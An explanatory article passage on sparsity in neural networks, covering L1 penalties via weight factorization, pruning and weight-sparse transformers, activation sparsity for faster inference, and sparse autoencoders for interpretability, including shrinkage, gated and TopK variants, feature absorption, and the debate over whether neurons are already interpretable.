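Another approach removes the kink altogether. Ziyin and Wang (2023), in *spred*, write each weight w as a product uv and apply ordinary weight decay to the two factors. The training program then minimizes

loss(uv) + κ(u² + v²).

Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, with equality when |u| = |v|. For example, a weight of 0.09 has a sum of squares of 0.18 when factored as 0.3 × 0.3, but 0.82 when factored as 0.9 × 0.1. For any given w = uv, the smallest possible value of κ(u² + v²) is therefore 2κ|w|, an L1 penalty of strength 2κ. The new objective is smooth wherever the original loss is, so it can be trained with gradient descent.

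Replacing w with the product uv and applying weight decay to both factors keeps the L1 penalty's threshold. Near u = v = 0, the loss changes by about g·uv, where g is its slope with respect to w. If |g| is below 2κ, the decay term outweighs any reduction in the loss, and both factors shrink towards zero. If |g| is above 2κ, some combination of signs for u and v lowers the sum of the loss and the decay term, so the weight can grow.

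Peter Hoff proved the equivalence for linear models in 2017. Ziyin and Wang extended it to any differentiable loss and showed that the local minima of the two problems match. The factors therefore add no bad minima, but they don't remove any that the L1 problem already had. The factors approach zero gradually, so the program can save time by stopping early and deleting weights below a small cutoff, about 0.001 for networks.

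The first test was a lasso problem with uncorrelated predictors, for which soft thresholding gives the exact answer. The method matched that answer at every penalty strength. Gradient descent on the ordinary L1 objective never reached a sparse solution with any of the four learning rates or two optimizers tested.

The second test classified patients from gene activity, using six datasets with about 300 samples and 40,000 measurements each. A linear model and a neural network that shared one set of selected genes together averaged 33.5% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for HSIC Lasso, an established nonlinear selection method, and 12.8% for a network with an L1 penalty trained by plain gradient descent. The linear model alone, trained with the product trick, reached 31.5%, so most of the gain came from solving the L1 problem properly rather than from the neural network. The comparison network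 with weight decay is a poor baseline because it scored below 1% on two datasets, far worse than guessing among about ten classes.

The compression results are stronger. ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, normally reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With the product trick, Ziyin and Wang removed all but one in 500 weights, leaving about 22,000, and kept accuracy above 90%. The best rival method they ran needed five times as many weights for the same accuracy. The trick made each pass through the training data take about 5% longer.

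The sum of the squares of K factors with product w is at least K|w|^(2/K), so using three factors with weight decay penalizes |w|^(2/3), which shrinks large weights less than the L1 penalty does. The drawback is that, during training, the loss's slope for each factor is its slope for the weight multiplied by all the other factors, and that product is tiny when the weight is small. With three equal factors and a weight of 0.001, each factor receives only a hundredth of the weight's slope.

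*Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a weight is the product of an odd number of equal factors, three or more, small gradient steps on those factors never carry it from −1 past zero, even when its best value is 1. The paper's method enlarges the steps near zero, which narrows the region where weights get stuck but also changes the penalty. With K factors, completely cancelling the small multiplier that shrinks the steps leaves a penalty on |w|^(1 + 1/K), and a power above 1 produces no exact zeros. The method therefore cancels only part of the multiplier, and two extra settings control how much.

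AdamW, a standard optimizer, also adjusts the step for each weight separately, so decaying the factors under AdamW may not produce the penalty that the algebra suggests. Xu and colleagues found that ResNet18 kept competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10 until more than 99% of its weights were removed. They tested image classifiers and small linear problems, and left language models for later work.

### Pruning and fixed limits

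Despite these results, engineers who want sparse weights seldom start with an L1 penalty. The dominant method is pruning, which in its simplest form means training the network, deleting the smallest weights and often training the rest a little more. Pruning lets the engineer choose directly how many weights remain, whereas with an L1 penalty that number depends on λ and has to be found by trial runs. The penalty also biases the remaining weights toward zero, and standard training software doesn't produce exact zeros without a proximal step or a trick like the one above. Ziyin and Wang object that pruning is separate from training, so it is hard to know what the whole procedure optimizes. Fleuret notes that weight penalties in general have a limited effect in large-scale deep learning, though they remain standard when data is scarce.

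A limit on the L0 count can also apply during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used one to train small transformer language models on Python code, so that the models would be easier to understand. After every AdamW step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Like subset selection, the limit doesn't shrink the weights it keeps.

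Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts had about a sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of ordinary models with the same overall loss. The part for quotation marks had nine connections, few enough to trace by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

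Penalizing a smooth approximation of the L0 count gave slightly higher loss than the fixed limit at every level of sparsity. However, the fixed limit does not eliminate dead units, and the training program had to leave most units at least four nonzero weights to reduce the number of dead ones. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors (GPUs) are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros.

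### Penalizing activations

A zero weight removes a connection for every input, while a zero activation switches a unit off only for the current input. A network can therefore have very sparse activations while nearly all its weights are nonzero.

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues applied an L1 penalty to activations in the feedforward layers to save computation. These layers process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately and hold more than two thirds of a large model's parameters. In the usual design, one matrix computes a gate value for each unit and a second computes a content value. The layer multiplies the two, and a third matrix turns the products into the output. Cetin and colleagues passed the gate values through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalized the average absolute value of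 the products.

Ordinary gradient descent works here because a ReLU outputs exactly zero for any negative input. The penalty only has to push a gate's input below zero, whereas it would have to bring a weight to exactly zero. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of 911 of the 5,632 units in each layer were active without the penalty. With a penalty strength of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average fell to 29, which is over 99% sparsity. The table gives mean accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests for the gated design and an older design without gates. The speedups are for running the trained model.

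| Penalty strength | Accuracy, gated | Speedup, gated | Accuracy, ungated | Speedup, ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.36% | – | 46.57% | – |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.20% | 17.9% | 46.46% | 11.2% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 44.83% | 25.5% | 44.71% | 13.1% |

Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop in accuracy up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, but these figures fit that description only up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. At the higher strength both designs lose more than 1.5 points, almost as much as the gap between their unpenalized models with 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. They recommend 2 × 10⁻⁵, and at that strength the result held across four model sizes:

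| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Speedup, running | Speedup, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | 17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | 20.5% | 21.9% |

The gains grow with model size, although the 21.9% for training also reflects a larger batch of data on each GPU. The speedups are only about a fifth, even with over 99% of the activations at zero, because the program must still compute every gate value to find which units are active, and the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, run as before.

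The number of active units varies widely with the input. Predictable fragments of web addresses, such as "nlm" and "gov", activate the fewest, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate many more. Some tokens activate over ten times the average number of units.

Other units are dead, meaning they never become active. At the recommended strength, more than 30% stayed at zero through an entire training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties raised the share. A gate that is negative on every input passes no gradient back to its weights, so gradient descent cannot revive it. Cetin and colleagues nearly eliminated dead units by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after each step. This kept the average number of active units at 29, with an accuracy of 46.6%. Starting the penalty later also prevented most dead units, but it left 108 units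 active on average and gave a speedup of only 1.9%.

The method depends on the ReLU. Many recent language models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which almost never outputs an exact zero. An unpenalized SiLU model scored 47.1%, so the switch to ReLU lowered accuracy more than the penalty did. The speedups also depend on GPU code that Cetin and colleagues wrote for this purpose, since standard routines for sparse matrices often run slower than ordinary dense multiplication.

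## Why did sparse autoencoders adopt the L1 penalty, and why have many dropped it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites another model's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from many. Researchers train SAEs to find out what a language model represents internally, because its individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For example, Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

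The superposition hypothesis proposes that such mixtures arise because a model stores more features than it has units, where a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Arabic. On this view, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and each unit contributes to many directions. For example, two units can store three features if the directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the inner products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the active feature is easy to identify. When two are active, each at strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once, which is why researchers look for sparse combinations of features.

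### The code as a lasso solution

Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model. The SAE's encoder turns x into a code f, and its decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. There are usually many more latents than activations. Over a large collection of activations, training minimizes the average of

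‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖f‖₁.

If the decoder were fixed, finding the best latents for given activations x would be a lasso problem with nonnegative coefficients. The response would be x minus b_dec, the predictors would be the decoder's directions, and the coefficients would be the latents. Since the squared error has no factor of one half here, the soft threshold is λ/2.

Solving a lasso for every token would be slow, so the encoder approximates the solution in one pass. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have unit length, the encoder can find the exact solution, because a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2 is soft thresholding for positive numbers. But an SAE with more latents than activations must have overlapping directions. In the earlier example, two predictors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and their correlations with the response are 3 and 2. With a threshold of 1, the lasso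 gives (2, 0), while thresholding both correlations at once gives (2, 1), which counts the overlap twice. A trained encoder can correct some of this double counting by using different directions from the decoder, but a single matrix cannot make the right correction for every combination of active latents.

A larger difference from the lasso is that a sparse autoencoder also learns its decoder. The recovery theorems of compressed sensing assume a known matrix, so they don't carry over. Learning the directions and the codes together comes from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to model how the brain represents images. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) cites experiments and theory in which an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. Those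 results apply to data that are sparse combinations of hidden directions, and it is only a hypothesis that a language model's activations have this structure.

The L1 penalty was a natural choice for training by gradient descent. Researchers care about the L0 count, but it changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training.

### Early results

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, mostly on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. To score a latent, they had a language model write a description of the texts that activated it, then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, latents scored higher than single units, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical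 methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Individual scores varied widely, with the first five latents in one layer scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's output. One latent was active on certain apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". In another test, the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They replaced some latents' values with those from a sentence about someone else and measured how far the predictions moved. For the same effect, they needed to change fewer latents than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage.

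Anthropic's SAEs, trained on a one-layer language model, had latents for things like Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. The company later found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model and strengthened it to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in nearly every answer.

### The rescaling loophole and shrinkage

Training can lower an SAE's L1 penalty without making the code any sparser. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, and repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small. In a lasso, the analyst fixes the predictors' units before fitting, but SAE training could keep changing the lengths of the decoder directions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore hold each direction at unit length. Another solution is to multiply each latent's penalty by the length of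 its direction, so that rescaling doesn't change the penalty.

Closing the loophole does not remove the shrinkage bias familiar from regression. For one latent with a unit-length direction and a true activation a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.4, an activation of 1 becomes 0.8, and an activation of 0.15 becomes zero.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. For each SAE, they calculated the number γ such that dividing all its reconstructions by γ brings them as close as possible to the original activations. In the example above, γ is 0.8, and without shrinkage it is 1. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on a one-layer model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ increased. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B,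 a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

### Separating detection from size

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an encoder both decides which latents are active and estimates how large they are, and that only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE therefore splits the encoder into a gate, which switches each latent on or off, and a second part, which computes its size. Both parts use the same directions, apart from a scaling factor for each latent, so the split adds few parameters.

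Gated sparse autoencoders use an on-off gate to decide whether each feature is active. The gate has no useful gradient, so they apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's input. That penalty alone would push every gate shut, so they add a third loss term, which penalizes the error when those same positive values reconstruct the activations through a frozen copy of the decoder.

The extra term makes each training step take about 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs they compared against 50% more latents. They measured fidelity by putting each SAE's reconstruction back into the language model and checking how much worse its predictions became. Gated SAEs had higher fidelity at a given number of active latents in all three models tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters. At many places in these models, they needed half as many active latents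 for the same fidelity, and γ was close to 1.

Correcting the shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned new sizes for its latents, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained, so the L1 penalty had apparently made the directions worse as well. Some of the gap may also come from measuring sparsity by L0, because ordinary SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents that raise the count but can be deleted with little harm to the reconstruction. The Gated SAEs' latents were also not clearly easier to interpret. In a blind comparison of 342 latents, rated from 0 to 2, they scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

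Because its two parts share directions, a Gated SAE is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, the JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. A later design keeps the JumpReLU but replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which adds c to the loss for every active latent. For a single unit-length direction, activating the latent reduces the squared error by a² and adds c to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss when a exceeds √c. Training has to approximate the slope around the threshold because the true L0 count has none.

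TopK SAEs have no penalty. The encoder keeps the K largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing K. The table shows what these rules do to activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 along three perpendicular directions.

| Rule | Code |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 | 0.8, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU with an L0 charge of 0.04 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

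The last two rules act like subset selection. A fixed K gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of latents. This is unlikely to suit every token, given how widely the number of active units varied in the language models of Cetin and colleagues.

By 2026 TopK had become a common choice, according to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for. Recent work also uses transcoders, which reconstruct the output of a later layer from the activations of an earlier one.

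### Absorption

These replacements remove shrinkage but not feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. Suppose that every text about dogs is also about animals. The model represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular directions of unit length, and a text about dogs activates both with size 1. If an SAE has one latent for each direction, the L1 penalty on such a text is 2λ. If the dog latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct both features on its own with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

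Both SAEs have two latents and reconstruct every text perfectly, but the one with the merged direction has the lower loss. Its animal latent is inactive on texts about dogs, so a researcher who labelled it "animals" after looking at texts about cats and horses would wrongly expect it to detect dogs too. Merging the directions works only because the dog feature never appears without the animal feature. To reconstruct "dog" alone, the SAE would need a negative value for the animal latent, which a ReLU rules out.

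Penalizing the number of active latents increases the incentive for absorption. The merged direction reduces the L1 penalty by 29%, but it reduces the L0 count by 50%, from 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, it also frees one of the K places for another latent. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' remark that recent TopK designs include changes to reduce absorption, which would be unnecessary if dropping the L1 penalty had eliminated it. A better approximation to the L0 count would not help here, because the sparsest code that reconstructs the data perfectly is not the one that matches the model's features.

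### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs also did poorly in two large practical evaluations from 2025, which Peng and colleagues review. Kantamneni and colleagues took 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers to answer them from a language model's activations. Classifiers that used an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than the SAE did. When they tried to make a model bring a given concept into its answers, asking for it in the prompt and training the model further both worked better than strengthening a latent.

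Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to a reconstruction containing less information than the original activations. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a code with less information could still be easier to learn from when examples are few. SAEs did not show this advantage in the tests with scarce data.

Their main argument is that these tests all start from a concept the researcher has already chosen, while SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, one can train an SAE on news headlines, find the latents that predict how many people click, and read the headlines that activate each latent to see what they have in common. A classifier can't find these concepts because it detects only the one it was trained for. Researchers have also used SAEs to find out which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers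 or completes a poem.

The distinction is sensible, though the evidence for the positive side is thinner. Peng and colleagues base that side on two lines of work, one partly their own, and neither is a large comparison like the two that found negative results. Absorption is also a problem for discovery. If the animal latent is inactive on dogs, a study of headlines could underestimate how much animals matter. But a researcher can check a candidate concept on fresh data without the SAE, so an imperfect latent can still be a useful hint.

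The negative results changed research plans. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes the team's wider move from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems with measurable results. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now puts more weight on safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months than on decomposing models completely.

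### Are the neurons readable after all?

A more basic objection is that SAEs solve a problem that may hardly exist. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures come from a concept that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

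The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Other studies support the general claim with different measurements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show whether a neuron adds different concepts on different occasions.

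*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If a model's activations are already sparse and interpretable, there is less reason to train an SAE.

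SAE researchers can reply that most of this evidence comes from neurons in the feedforward layers. Many SAEs, including most of those that Cunningham and colleagues trained, work on the residual stream, where there is little reason for a feature to line up with a single unit. Linsefors (2026) makes the same distinction in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the feedforward neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. This only partially supports SAEs, because Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a useful concept in practice.

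The number of neurons is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or roughly 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with 2 to 200 active latents at one layer of a smaller model. The two counts aren't matched for fidelity, but they show why someone tracing a computation by hand might want fewer active units, even if every neuron were readable.

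Neurons need no extra training, but their practical record so far is mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and SAEs fell short there too.

Both approaches tie concepts to fixed directions, an assumption that Hewitt (2026) questions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at different strengths. If strength can change what a direction does, an SAE that estimates a feature's strength as 0.8 when it is really 1 might misstate the feature's meaning as well as its size. But Hewitt searched for a direction with this property, so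 the result shows that a model can respond this way, not how often its ordinary features do.
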